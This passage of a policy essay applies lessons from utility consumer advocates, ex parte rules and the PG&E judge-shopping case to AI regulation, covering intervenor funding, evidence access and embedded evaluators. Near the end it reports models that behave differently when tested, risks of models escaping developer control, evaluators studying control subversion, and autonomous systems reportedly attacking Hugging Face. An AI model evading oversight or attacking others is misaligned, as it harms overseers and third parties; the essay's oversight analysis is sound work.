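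| Office | Where it sits | Who chooses the head | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Inside the utility commission | Governor, with Senate confirmation | 183 authorised positions | $54.9 million |
| Maryland | Separate agency | Attorney general | About 30 | About $8 million |
| Ohio | Separate agency | A nine-member board that the attorney general appoints | About 35 | $6.7 million |
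| Wisconsin | Private non-profit | Its board | 6 | About $1 million |

A separate agency has only one job, but it is small and has few allies when legislators write the budget. An attorney general has more political weight and can often also sue companies under general consumer law. But an attorney general who hopes to become governor may not want to oppose a popular new factory, and an advocate in that office usually has to accept that decision.

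An office inside the regulator can save money by sharing its buildings, data and technical staff, but the same people may end up both arguing a case and advising the judges. California's commission worked this way until 1984, when it set up a separate branch to argue for customers, according to the Public Advocates Office's *Our History*. A 1996 law made the branch independent in policy and budget and let the governor appoint its director. Today the commission must keep anyone who argues the office's side of a case from advising those who will decide it, but the office still gets most of its lawyers from the commission's legal department.

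California's director serves at the governor's pleasure, so the governor can dismiss a director who becomes inconvenient. Maine's advocate has a four-year term. The only ground for removal in the chapter is a wilful violation of the chapter's rules, and removal requires either an address by both houses of the legislature or impeachment.

Katz gives an example of why protection from dismissal matters. In 2013, when she was Connecticut's Consumer Counsel, senior state officials wanted to auction more than 800,000 household electricity accounts to independent suppliers, which might have raised $100 million for a state with a large deficit. She publicly opposed the sale because it would have moved customers to unregulated companies without their consent, and she knew that this put her office at risk. The advocates Katz and Schneider interviewed generally agreed that protection from dismissal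 made it easier to take unpopular positions. However, Katz and Schneider know of no research on whether better-protected offices get better results.

### How governments weaken an advocate

Ohio's Office of the Consumers' Counsel had the kind of protection reformers usually recommend, since a board chose its head and a fee on utilities funded it. In 2011 its annual budget was $8.5 million, and it took part in about 200 cases a year. Associated Press' *Ohio gov seeks to halve utility watchdog funding* reported that Governor John Kasich proposed cutting that budget to $4.1 million.

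Legislators phased in the cut, allowing $5.6 million in the first year and $4.1 million in the second, according to Innovation Ohio (2011), an advocacy group that criticised the cut. The office laid off thirty people and eliminated ten vacant positions. It also closed its call centre and planned to argue far fewer cases, according to Associated Press' *Ohio consumer agency cuts staff amid lower funding*. Its head, Janine Migden-Ostrander, resigned that September. In WOSU Public Media's *Ohio Consumers' Counsel Resigns* (2011), she said conditions had made it impossible to serve as an advocate who got results for the public.

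The cut did not reduce Ohio's deficit, because the office's money came from a fee on utilities, not from taxes. A spokeswoman for Kasich replied that a fee was still taxpayers' money. The fee did not protect the office's budget, because legislators decided how much of the revenue the office could spend. Fourteen years later, the office still has less money than it had before the cut, even without adjusting for inflation.

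Georgia's legislators went further, ending funding for the state's Consumers' Utility Counsel in 2008, during the recession, and repealing the law that established it two years later. Inside Climate News' *Georgia Hasn’t Had a Consumer Advocate for Electric Ratepayers for 18 Years* describes attempts to restore it. A bill passed the state Senate in 2024 but stalled in the House. Similar bills cleared a Senate committee in 2025 and 2026, but the 2026 bill died when the Rules Committee chair did not call a vote on it. He had questioned whether the office was worth about $1 million a year, and had received campaign donations from Georgia Power, the state's largest electricity company.

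The commission's staff in Georgia include a team that represents households and small businesses but works for the commissioners. In one case the team reached a settlement with Georgia Power that let the company charge customers $7.56 billion for new nuclear reactors, and the commission approved it in a single day. Environmental groups often testify but cannot take part directly in settlement talks. An official advocate could have joined the talks in this case, although nobody can know whether customers would have paid less.

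A governor can also change what an advocate's office does by replacing its head. When Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, announced that Abby Gray would lead the state's Office of Utility Consumer Counselor, he asked for a review of utilities' profits and said that shareholders should bear more of the cost of doing business. Tomich quotes his announcement as saying, "We can't take it anymore." Customers may well welcome this, but the same power usually lets a governor tell a later advocate to be more lenient with companies.

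An advocate's office can weaken without anyone attacking it if its workload grows faster than its staff. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) points out that the California office's staff has hardly grown since 2017, while the electricity company PG&E has asked for more money in more cases. Ava is a public electricity supplier in PG&E's territory, so it has its own reasons to want closer scrutiny of the company, but the office's own figures show only five more authorised positions in 2025–26 than three years earlier.

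For AI, a legislature could put the rate of the levy in the statute and let the office spend whatever it raises, without a yearly appropriation. Opponents would then have to change the law to cut the office's income, which would be harder but not impossible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator of lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 Congress reduced the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

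### Does an AI advocate need a single client?

Low bills are a convenient goal because they give everyone in the office a clear direction. The advocates Katz and Schneider interviewed all said they returned to their mission whenever a decision was difficult. An AI advocate required by law only to "represent the public" would have much less to guide it. In the security-model case, it could argue for a general release on behalf of small software firms or for a refusal on behalf of freelance testers, and either position would fit the law. The head of the office would choose, probably taking into account the views of whoever could dismiss them.

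Utility advocates no longer represent a single interest either. Households with solar panels, for example, are split from those without. Maine's legislature dealt with such conflicts by ranking the people its advocate represents. Low-income consumers come first, followed by other households, small businesses, and then anyone else the advocate finds inadequately represented. The advocate does not have to take up a group's cause if doing so would harm consumers overall. Since 2025 the Maine Legislature's *§1702. Duties* has also required the advocate's positions to be consistent with meeting the state's climate targets at a reasonable cost to customers.

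An AI law could use a similar ranking. The first group might be people who have never dealt with the company but could be killed or injured, or lose an essential service. People whose jobs, loans or benefits a model may affect could come next. Paying customers could come last, since the company already has a reason to listen to them. Under this ranking, the advocate in the security-model case would represent the hospital patients.

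It would still have to work out what to ask for, since a delay could help or harm those patients. A utility advocate rarely has this problem, because customers who want lower bills want a smaller rate increase. An AI advocate can therefore do without a single client interest, but it needs a ranking of interests set by the legislature. It will also depend more on evidence than a utility advocate does. It should have to publish its reasons for each position, including whose interests it decided against, so that those people know they need another representative.

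### Attorneys general, safety institutes or a new office

State attorneys general could start soonest, since some already argue data-centre cases and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let any of them see companies' reports. But attorneys general often also represent state agencies, so if the advocate appealed a state AI agency's decision, the same office might be on both sides. Maine avoids this by letting its advocate use its own lawyers, and an AI unit would need to be able to do the same.

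Attorneys general would also need better information about whom AI is harming. Frazier, who also proposed the citizens' council on model constitutions, suggests a national website where people could report their experiences with AI in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (2026). All fifty states would ideally share the site, perhaps through the National Association of Attorneys General. It would invite positive and neutral reports as well as complaints, keep personal details out of public summaries and screen out fakes. Frazier wants it to guide enforcement and discourage unnecessary laws. The proposal does not include an advocate with a right to join cases, but the site could give one early evidence. It would miss people who do not know that a model affected them.

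The Commerce Department's AI safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already employs people who can test models, which few lawyers in an attorney general's office can do. But the FRONTIER Act would put the regulator in the same department, so the center's staff could end up advising the official they were supposed to argue against. The center would probably also need the Justice Department's permission to appeal, since that department normally represents federal agencies in court. Where testing depends on a company's cooperation, the company may be less willing to help people who plan to testify against it. The center would be more useful if it gave test results to every party instead of advocating for one.

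A new federal office would avoid most of these conflicts, but the president might be able to fire its head easily. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the president remove the bureau's single director only for cause. An advocate who can only argue and appeal has far less power than that director, so a court might allow some protection from removal, but Congress should not rely on that. A state would have more freedom to copy Maine.

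The cost should not be a serious obstacle. Ohio's fee comes to about 3 cents for every $100 that customers pay. If five AI companies each had $5 billion in revenue, the same rate would raise

5 × $5 billion × 0.0003 = $7.5 million a year.

The budget of California's advocate is about $300,000 per authorised position, so $7.5 million would pay for about twenty-five people. That may be optimistic, since utility advocates already struggle to match the salaries that utilities and even commissions offer, and AI companies pay their researchers much more. The office could bill the company for expensive one-off work. Vermont and the District of Columbia let their advocates hire witnesses at the utility's expense, and California sets aside up to $3 million a year for contracts that utilities reimburse, such as audits of a merger.

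Until some government has to approve or reject models, though, a staff of twenty-five would have few cases to join. A state could begin with two or three lawyers and a technical expert in the attorney general's office. In New York, for example, they could comment on the rules that the state's new AI oversight office writes. The state could expand the team if it later gave that office more to decide.

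### An advocate and funded groups together

Opponents of public advocates usually say that somebody else already does the work. Georgia's Republican commissioners pointed to their own staff. In Ohio, Kasich mainly argued that the advocate's work overlapped with the utility commission's. His best example, reported in The Vindicator's *Watchdog about to lose bite*, was that the commission had a call centre with thirty-three operators while the advocate had another with ten.

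He had a point that a household with a billing problem may not need two numbers to call. But at least thirty of the forty positions the advocate lost were for work other than answering telephones, including cases in which the advocate argued against what the commission wanted to do. The commission's own staff could hardly take over those cases.

Paying private groups as well as an advocate invites the same complaint. If the advocate and a consumer group each hire an economist to check the same forecast, customers may pay for both. A second opinion is sometimes worth having, but a fund with limited money should decide deliberately when to pay for one. Soon after a case opens, the advocate could publish a list of the issues it intends to cover. The board that awards grants could then give priority to groups with different evidence or a different position. It should not rule out all grants for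 work on the listed issues, because that would repeat Colorado's mistake.

Working this way, the advocate and outside groups can make each other more useful. Clodfelter found that when seven or more groups took part in a North Carolina case, the advocate could leave some issues to them and spend its time on other issues. In the security-model case, the advocate could examine the company's tests while the patients' group showed how slowly hospitals install repairs. The group could also say openly that the advocate had chosen the wrong remedy, which the advocate's own staff could hardly do.

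Funding private groups also gives some protection against a hostile legislature. If Ohio had paid private groups from a separate fund in 2011, some of them could have taken on cases that the advocate had to drop. This works only if the two budgets are separate, because a legislature that pays for both from one account can cut both with one vote.

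## Controlling private contact between companies and regulators

Suppose the patients' group and a public advocate put evidence on the record that hospitals take eleven months to repair vulnerable software. The company wants to limit its security model to vetted users for only six months. A week before the decision, one of its executives tells the head of the agency over lunch that the main suppliers of hospital software have promised to finish their repairs in four months. The group's expert knows that those suppliers serve only a third of hospitals, but she has no chance to respond because she wasn't there. The agency approves the six months and cites evidence from the record, and the group never learns what persuaded the agency's head.

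In this example, the public has paid for evidence that addressed the wrong argument. In *Electric Power Supply Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit repeated an earlier ruling that a party can respond effectively only if it knows what arguments the decision-maker has heard. In *Decision on Joint Motion of the City of San Bruno*, California administrative law judge Mason (2017) quotes a state court that went further, saying that if an official uses evidence from outside the record, there has been no hearing on that evidence.

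### A ban, equal access or disclosure

A regulator can ban private contact about a case, allow it if the other parties get meetings of their own, or allow it if someone reports it afterwards. Until 2017 the CPUC used all three rules. It banned private contact in enforcement cases and placed no limits on it in cases about industry-wide policy. In rate cases, a company could meet a commissioner alone if it gave the other parties three days' notice and each could have a meeting of the same length. The company then had three working days to file a description of what it had said, but did not have to report what the commissioner had said. It could meet a commissioner's adviser without advance notice.

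Equal access favoured parties with more staff. In their *Report to the California Public Utilities Commission Regarding Ex Parte Communications*, Strumwasser, Palmer and Larson (2015) counted 9,814 reported contacts in rate cases from 2001 to 2013, or about 755 a year. In a typical case involving a major utility, the utility reported 80 to 100 per cent more contacts than the state's advocate or the most active consumer group. Most contacts took place after the judge published a proposed decision and before the commissioners voted, which left little time to reply.

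One telecommunications company averaged more than twelve reported contacts per case. If the patients' group had to answer twelve meetings, and each answer took a lawyer three and a half hours at $500 an hour, the cost would be

12 × 3.5 × $500 = $21,000,

which is more than the group has in the bank.

Disclosure costs intervenors less but also gives them less information. Opponents of private meetings told Strumwasser and colleagues that companies wrote their notices to conceal what they had said. What commissioners said could matter even more. Several people recalled that commissioners or their advisers would ask a utility, "What do you really need?" A rate case may produce thousands of pages of evidence on what a utility objectively needs, but this question invites the utility to say how far below its request it would settle. An intervenor's economist can dispute the evidence but takes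 no part in this bargaining.

### What federal law bans

The federal Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which sets the general rules for how US agencies make decisions, has banned ex parte contact since 1976, but only in cases that another statute requires the agency to decide on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. In these cases, people outside the agency who have a special interest in the outcome may not privately discuss the merits with an official likely to take part in the decision, and the official may not raise the merits privately with them. The ban covers public interest groups and public officials as well as companies. It starts when the agency announces the hearing, or earlier for anyone who knows the announcement is coming.

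If someone breaks the ban, the agency must put the communication on the public record and let the other parties respond. It can also order a party that knowingly broke the ban to explain why it should not lose the case for that reason. Officials may still answer questions about a case's progress and hold general discussions about an industry. The congressional report on the ban, which the D.C. Circuit quoted in 2004, said officials should treat a conversation as ex parte when in doubt.

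The 2004 case was about private "market monitors", who watch electricity markets and report to FERC. FERC had exempted many of their conversations with its staff from the ban on private contact, but the court held that no agency could make its own exceptions. The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act would also be private organisations reporting to a regulator. If their findings were at issue in a formal case, the regulator could not let them brief its decision-makers privately unless Congress allowed it.

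The APA's ban does not cover informal, notice-and-comment rulemaking. The D.C. Circuit tried to restrict private contact there too in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), a dispute about which films and sports pay-television channels could show. It told officials to refuse private discussions once they had published a proposed rule, and to put any that occurred in the public file immediately. The court could not undo the private contacts that had already taken place, so it ordered a hearing to find out who had said what to the FCC's commissioners. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but wanted to limit the restriction to rules that settle competing private claims to something valuable.

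Later decisions moved towards MacKinnon's view. ACUS, the federal government's advisory body on administrative procedure, had also recommended against a general ban on private contact in rulemaking. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), environmentalists challenged a pollution standard for coal power stations. After the comment period closed, Environmental Protection Agency officials had met interest groups, the Senate majority leader and President Carter, according to Cato Institute's *Regulatory Oversight Wins Court*. The D.C. Circuit allowed the meetings. Environmental Law Reporter (1981) said this part of the ruling might become a landmark.

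Most AI decisions under the current bills would fall outside the APA's ban on private contact. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks would be informal rules, so a company could probably meet officials privately even after the public comment period had closed. Emergency orders and assessors' licences concern particular organisations and models, but the ban would cover them only if courts read the FRONTIER Act as requiring a hearing on the record. Under California's SB 53, officials don't approve anything, so there is no pending case to protect. There was also no pending case when OpenAI talked with the government about releasing GPT-5.6.

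A legislature that wants a ban on private contact in AI cases should therefore write one into the AI statute. An agency could also adopt its own rules, as the FCC has done. The FCC restricts private contact in some proceedings, permits it in others if the parties disclose it, and exempts the rest.

### How PG&E got the judge it wanted

In December 2013 the California utility PG&E asked the CPUC to set its rates for transporting and storing gas. The emails attached to *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Notice of Improper Ex Parte Communications* (2014) show how Brian Cherry, the utility's vice-president for regulatory relations, tried to get administrative law judge John Wong assigned to the case.

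On 17 January 2014, the commission's calendar listed a different judge. Cherry complained that morning to the commission's president, Michael Peevey, to Peevey's chief of staff and to another commissioner, Mike Florio. The chief of staff offered to see whether anything could be done. Florio replied that he was "horrified" by the choice, advised PG&E to reject the judge and promised to do what he could.

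PG&E could have rejected the judge openly. California lets each party remove one judge from a case without giving a reason, but the party must then accept whoever is assigned next. Peevey's chief of staff warned Cherry that he might get someone worse. Five days later she told him that the case would go to Julie Halligan, a judge with experience of gas pipelines, and he objected that Halligan had been hard on PG&E. On 27 January she wrote that Wong would hear it. PG&E had avoided two judges, one more than the open procedure allowed, and had got the judge it asked for.

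The emails became public as a result of a PG&E gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, near San Francisco, in September 2010. The city asked the commission for records, waited more than ten months on four requests and sued in February 2014. According to SFBay, the lawsuit forced the commission to hand over more than 7,000 pages of its communications with PG&E. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fined $1 million for improper emails to state utility regulators* (2014) reported that PG&E then searched 65,000 of its own emails and found about twenty on the choice of judge.

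PG&E reported those emails to the commission in September 2014. The same day, the commission announced that Peevey's chief of staff had resigned at his request and that Peevey would take no further part in the rate case or the penalty cases over the explosion (CPUC 2014). Florio said that he had taken no action on PG&E's request but should not have answered it. PG&E dismissed three executives. The chief administrative law judge took the rate case away from Wong but called Wong "an asset to the Commission", according to Utility Dive.

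In November the three remaining commissioners fined PG&E $1.05 million. They also made its shareholders cover the cost to customers of a five-month delay caused by the investigation, as Bay City News reported. Associated Press (2014) put that cost at up to $400 million. For a year, PG&E could not hold individual meetings with decision-makers in any rate case.

The judge-selection emails led to the discovery of older contacts. PG&E did not report a May 2010 conversation with a commissioner until October 2014. Washington Examiner's *California utility faces penalty in judge-shopping* describes emails about a 2010 dinner at which Peevey sought $1.1 million in political and other donations while he and Cherry discussed at least five matters before the commission.

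The commission opened a wider investigation in 2015, in which the parties catalogued 180 actual or possible contacts. They agreed to a settlement worth $86.5 million, including a $1 million fine payable to the state. Mason thought the fine was far too low for violations he called "flagrant and pervasive", and proposed $12 million. The commission approved the larger fine in April 2018, bringing the total to $97.5 million, according to Associated Press (2018). Of that total, $73.5 million was revenue that PG&E had to forgo. By then the company had disclosed more emails, and CPUC's *Order Extending Statutory Deadline* (2019) shows that the parties were still settling that part of the case in July 2019.

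### Why the rules had not stopped it

The CPUC already banned private contact about the choice of judge, so a stricter rule alone would not have prevented this. The rules relied on the company to report its contacts, even those an official had started, and officials did not have to file anything. If neither side disclosed a contact, the other parties had no way to find out.

Strumwasser and colleagues also blamed weak penalties and the example set by the commission's leaders. They recommended banning private contact in rate cases altogether and appointing an independent ethics officer. They would still have allowed private contact in industry-wide cases, but wanted the decision-maker to report what both sides said.

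The legislature responded with SB 215, which took effect in January 2017. Mondaq's *New legislation changes rules for ex parte communications at the CPUC* calls it one of the few commission reform bills to pass that year. The law let the state attorney general sue commissioners and staff who broke the rules. It still allowed companies to hold individual meetings in rate cases, as long as the other parties received notice and equal time.

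San Bruno discovered the contacts because it had a reason to look, money for a lawsuit and a public records law that covered the emails. In AI cases, public records laws might not cover such emails, given the exemptions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Legislators have good reasons to keep some safety reports secret, but they should make sure the exemptions do not also cover officials' calendars or their emails about who will decide a case.

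### Sorting contacts at an AI agency

An AI regulator could not do its job under a complete ban on private contact with companies. Its inspectors may need to ask a company's engineers every day how a test worked, and a government safety institute needs the company's help to run an unreleased model. Some conversations will concern classified intelligence or a flaw that criminals could exploit within hours. Frye (2014), a lawyer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an exception to that agency's restrictions for matters not at issue in a proceeding. Inspectors can therefore discuss a reactor's pumps with its owner while the proceeding deals with a dispute about something else.

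An AI agency could use the same idea to separate routine supervision and emergencies from contested decisions.

| Kind of contact | What a company and officials may discuss privately | What officials log | Who sees the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine supervision | Tests, incidents and technical questions outside any contested case | Date, names, subject and documents exchanged | The public, every month, with secrets removed |
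| Emergency | Whatever they must discuss to contain an immediate danger | The same details, plus what each side said and agreed | The public advocate within 24 hours; other parties within five days, or a summary if the details are still dangerous |
| Contested decision | Filing dates and formats, but not the merits or the choice of decision-maker | Any improper contact, including what each side said | All parties within one working day |

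The restrictions for contested decisions should begin when a company tells the agency that it plans to apply, or when it files if it gives no notice. Otherwise the company could make its case privately the week before the restrictions begin. When a case opens, the agency should also add the previous 90 days of routine contact logs to the record. Of the 180 contacts in the PG&E investigation, a group of 135 consisted mostly of emails passing on material such as news articles and analysts' reports. One such email may be harmless, but the other parties could see from a log if a company had sent officials thirty articles on the benefits of early release.

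During a contested case, inspectors could keep supervising the company's existing models, but they should not advise the people deciding the case and should give any relevant evidence on the record. Keeping these roles separate will strain a small agency's staff. If an agency employs ten people who can test models and assigns three to advise the decision-makers, only seven are left for supervision.

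A company that discovers that thieves have copied its model should be able to phone any official it can reach, at any hour. If its executive also asks for a faster decision on the next model, the official should refuse to discuss that request and log it as improper contact. The emergency label should expire after seven days unless a senior official renews it in writing, so that companies can't present ordinary lobbying as an emergency. An agency may have to issue a temporary order based on a private call, but it should put the evidence on the record before extending the order. If the evidence is classified, a lawyer with a security clearance in the public advocate's office could at least test it.

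The limits should apply equally to intervenors, the advocate and private assessors. They should also cover people who carry messages for a party, such as an investor, a trade association or a former colleague who now works for the company. In 2011, for example, a lawyer sent PG&E's executives a summary of his meeting with a commissioner about who should pay for pipeline work. Presidents and legislators may be harder to restrict, as *Sierra Club v. Costle* suggests, but officials can still log what these politicians say about a case.

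Companies should keep their own logs, so that an ethics officer can compare them with the agency's. This would catch carelessness but not two people who had agreed to keep a conversation secret, so the officer should also read a random sample of officials' emails. If the officer reads 5 per cent of them, the chance of seeing at least one of twenty improper emails is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

That is a reasonable deterrent, although it would miss anything said over dinner.

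The PG&E case also suggests a better penalty than a fixed fine. An agency that discovers an improper contact could suspend its review of the application until the other parties have replied, and make the company pay for their replies. A company with $5 billion in revenue would hardly notice a $1 million fine, but it might care a great deal about losing a month before a release.

### When a conversation would clear things up

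People who work in utility regulation have a serious objection to strict limits. Westbrook and colleagues report that some California cases have dozens or even hundreds of parties, which makes it hard to arrange a direct conversation with a commissioner, even to correct a simple misreading. Defenders of private meetings told Strumwasser and colleagues that a commissioner can't read thousands of pages, but that a party can point to the evidence that matters in half an hour. Some intervenors agreed and considered these meetings their best chance to be heard.

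In an AI case, an official who misread a test result could hold up a useful model for weeks. The agency could avoid a long delay without allowing a private conversation by arranging a recorded call at one day's notice, open to every party but limited to a single question. The company could explain the result in ten minutes, and the patients' group's expert could say whether the official had misread it, which is sometimes the very point in dispute.

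Behles and Weissman (2015), in *Ex Parte Requirements at the California Public Utility Commission*, found that most other states' utility commissions do not allow private meetings when making comparable decisions, and neither do federal regulators or California's other agencies. Their comparison shows that a ban is workable, though not that it leads to better decisions. Strumwasser and colleagues concluded that California's commissioners could get the information they needed from oral argument, meetings open to all parties and more frequent public sessions.

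Open calls would still have drawbacks. A company may be less frank about a weakness in its model when its opponents are listening, and it will rarely say in front of them what compromise it would accept. A mediator with no part in the decision could hear offers of compromise privately. A small group may also be unable to get its expert onto a call at a day's notice, so the agency should post the recording and give everyone two working days to reply.

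## Giving intervenors evidence and technical help

On that recorded call, the patients' group's expert can correct the official only if she has seen the test result herself. If the company has kept its test files secret, she has to work from a public summary, and a larger grant will only pay for more analysis of that summary.

The public version of a company's risk report can leave out important evidence. Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 report on the risks of its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company reported in the public version that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate, given in the private version, was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".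 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An intervenor with only the public version would have had much less reason to raise that possibility.

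### How a party gets evidence in a utility case

Parties to a utility case get the company's evidence through discovery, the exchange of information before a hearing. If a utility forecasts that it needs 400 new transformers, a consumer group's economist can send written questions, called a data request. She might ask for the failure records behind the forecast and the spreadsheet with its formulas intact. The company often has about ten working days to answer or object. Its answer usually leads to a second request, for instance because the spreadsheet shows that an engineer assumed twice last year's failure rate. If the company refuses to answer a request, the group normally has to try to settle the dispute with the company before asking the judge to order an answer. The economist then attaches the useful answers to her testimony, which puts them on the record.

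Companies can't usually withhold a document just because it is confidential. The judge issues a protective order that lets named lawyers and experts read it if they promise to use it only in that case and show it to no one else. An economist who testifies files one version of her testimony for the commission and another, with the secret figures blacked out, for the public. Competitors may be allowed to see less than other parties. California's commission, for example, has generally let consumer groups see confidential data on electricity purchases that it kept from companies trading in the same market. The disputes that TURN won in the AT&T merger case were over access to confidential information.

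Even the group that hired the economist may not learn what she read. She can tell the group's board that the forecast is too high, but she may not be able to explain why, so the board has to trust her when it decides whether to settle.

Anthropic has already answered similar questions voluntarily. For a review of one of its risk reports, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of another report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). If Anthropic had declined, METR could not have asked a judge to order it to answer.

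Discovery at the pace of a rate case would be too slow for some AI decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, outsiders would have at most 40 days. Two 14-day rounds of questions and a week for one dispute would use up 35 of them. An AI agency should therefore require the company to give the main files to every party's approved experts on the first day, and reserve data requests for whatever is missing.

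### What an AI intervenor would ask for

In the security-model case, the expert would start with the full test results. She would want to know which hospital systems the company tested, how many attempts the model had at each, and which runs the company discarded. A low success rate would mean little if every system in the test already had this year's security patches.

She would also want records of how the company applied its safety framework, including who decided that the risk was acceptable and whether anyone inside disagreed. The published framework may not be enough. OpenAI, for example, describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the safety and security framework it uses under the EU's code of practice. Reports of incidents with earlier models would help show whether the safeguards worked. Because of SB 53's exemption for these reports, a California agency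 would need separate authority to give them to the parties.

To test something the company never tested, such as an attack on a hospital with ten-year-old equipment, she would need supervised access to the model as well as documents. Companies have allowed this too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

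Intervenors will need more than access to the finished model to answer some questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it does in ordinary use. An expert studying what criminals could do with a released model can mostly work with the finished product, but one studying whether a model might escape its developer's control also needs training records and internal logs.

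### Sorting secrets by the harm they could do

Companies tend to mark whole files confidential, although the files may contain several kinds of secret that call for different precautions.

Trade secrets include training methods and the amount of computing power used to develop a model. Disclosing them would mainly hurt the company, and a protective order that bars its competitors from seeing them would prevent most of that harm. The order has to be stricter than in a rate case, because an AI expert who sees the material may go to work for a competitor the next year. AI companies can also present a trade secret as a safety matter. When Anthropic redacted parts of a METR assessment this autumn, it said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If speeding up competitors is dangerous, a company could withhold almost any technical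 detail on safety grounds. An agency should therefore require the company to state, for each passage it wants to withhold, what harm it expects from disclosure and who would be harmed.

Personal data would appear mostly in incident reports and records of users' conversations. Those users have no lawyer in the case. The company can remove names, but someone who describes a rare illness and a small town may still be easy to identify, so experts should see only samples of the conversations.

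Disclosing security-sensitive details, such as a working method of breaking into hospital software, could do irreversible harm to people outside the case, but such details are probably a small part of most files. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI models' behaviour, treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm and a specific technical fix exists. Most of the problems Transluce finds are instead "behavioral flaws", such as patterns that make a model unreliable. In the security-model case, the list of unrepaired flaws that the model found is dangerous to disclose, but the percentage of hospitals that have them is much less so. The list becomes less dangerous as hospitals make the repairs, so an order to keep it secret should have an end date.

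### Four ways to show secret evidence

The cheapest method is a redacted document or a summary, which everyone can read. But the company usually writes it, and readers can't judge what was left out. An independent reader who sees the original can help. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared it with the original and assessed whether it agreed with the company's reasons for the redactions. An agency could appoint someone to do the same in every case, with the power to send back a misleading summary.

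Trade secrets should normally be shown to named experts under a protective order, because the experts can then check the evidence itself. But under such an order, leaks can be punished only after they happen, and the order does little to prevent theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An intervenor such as a patients' group that keeps its files on a shared drive would be an easier target.

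A secure reading room lets experts read the files and run supervised tests on the model, using computers that can't copy anything out. This is slow and expensive for a small group. At $500 an hour, forty hours in the room would cost an intervenor $20,000, which is all the money the patients' group has. Whoever runs the room can also see what the expert searches for. If the company runs it, the company will know her argument before she makes it, so the agency should run the room and withhold the search records from both sides.

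A government can appoint a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to handle evidence too dangerous to show even to these experts. Britain created this role in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security, and Parliament extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases in 2013. The advocate reads the secret evidence, argues that the government should disclose more of it and challenges the rest in a hearing that the affected person can't attend. After reading the evidence, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with that person, even to ask where they were on a day when a secret report places them in Leeds. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, had to learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates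 effective instructions.

The American version is weaker. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outsiders with security clearances, and it must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The outsider advises the court rather than representing a client.

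In the security-model case, a cleared advocate might read that the model can break into a certain brand of infusion pump. The patients' group knows how many hospitals use that pump, but the advocate can't ask without revealing the secret. The group could reduce this problem by briefing the advocate thoroughly before they open the file. A judge could also approve a question that covers twenty brands of equipment, so the group can't tell which one matters. These measures help only with questions that somebody thinks to ask, so an agency should send as little evidence as possible to closed hearings, and should still tell each party the main finding against its position.

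### What outside evaluators received in late 2026

Late in 2026, two frontier AI companies let outsiders work inside their offices. In September, Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman's promise followed revelations that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

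Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced the arrangement with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced assessments with four organisations. OpenAI lets its assessors publish independently but can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Work and access | Further limits on what the evaluator may publish |
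|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their controls | No redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable; employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
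| OpenAI and METR | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | None announced beyond the general terms |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | None announced beyond the general terms |

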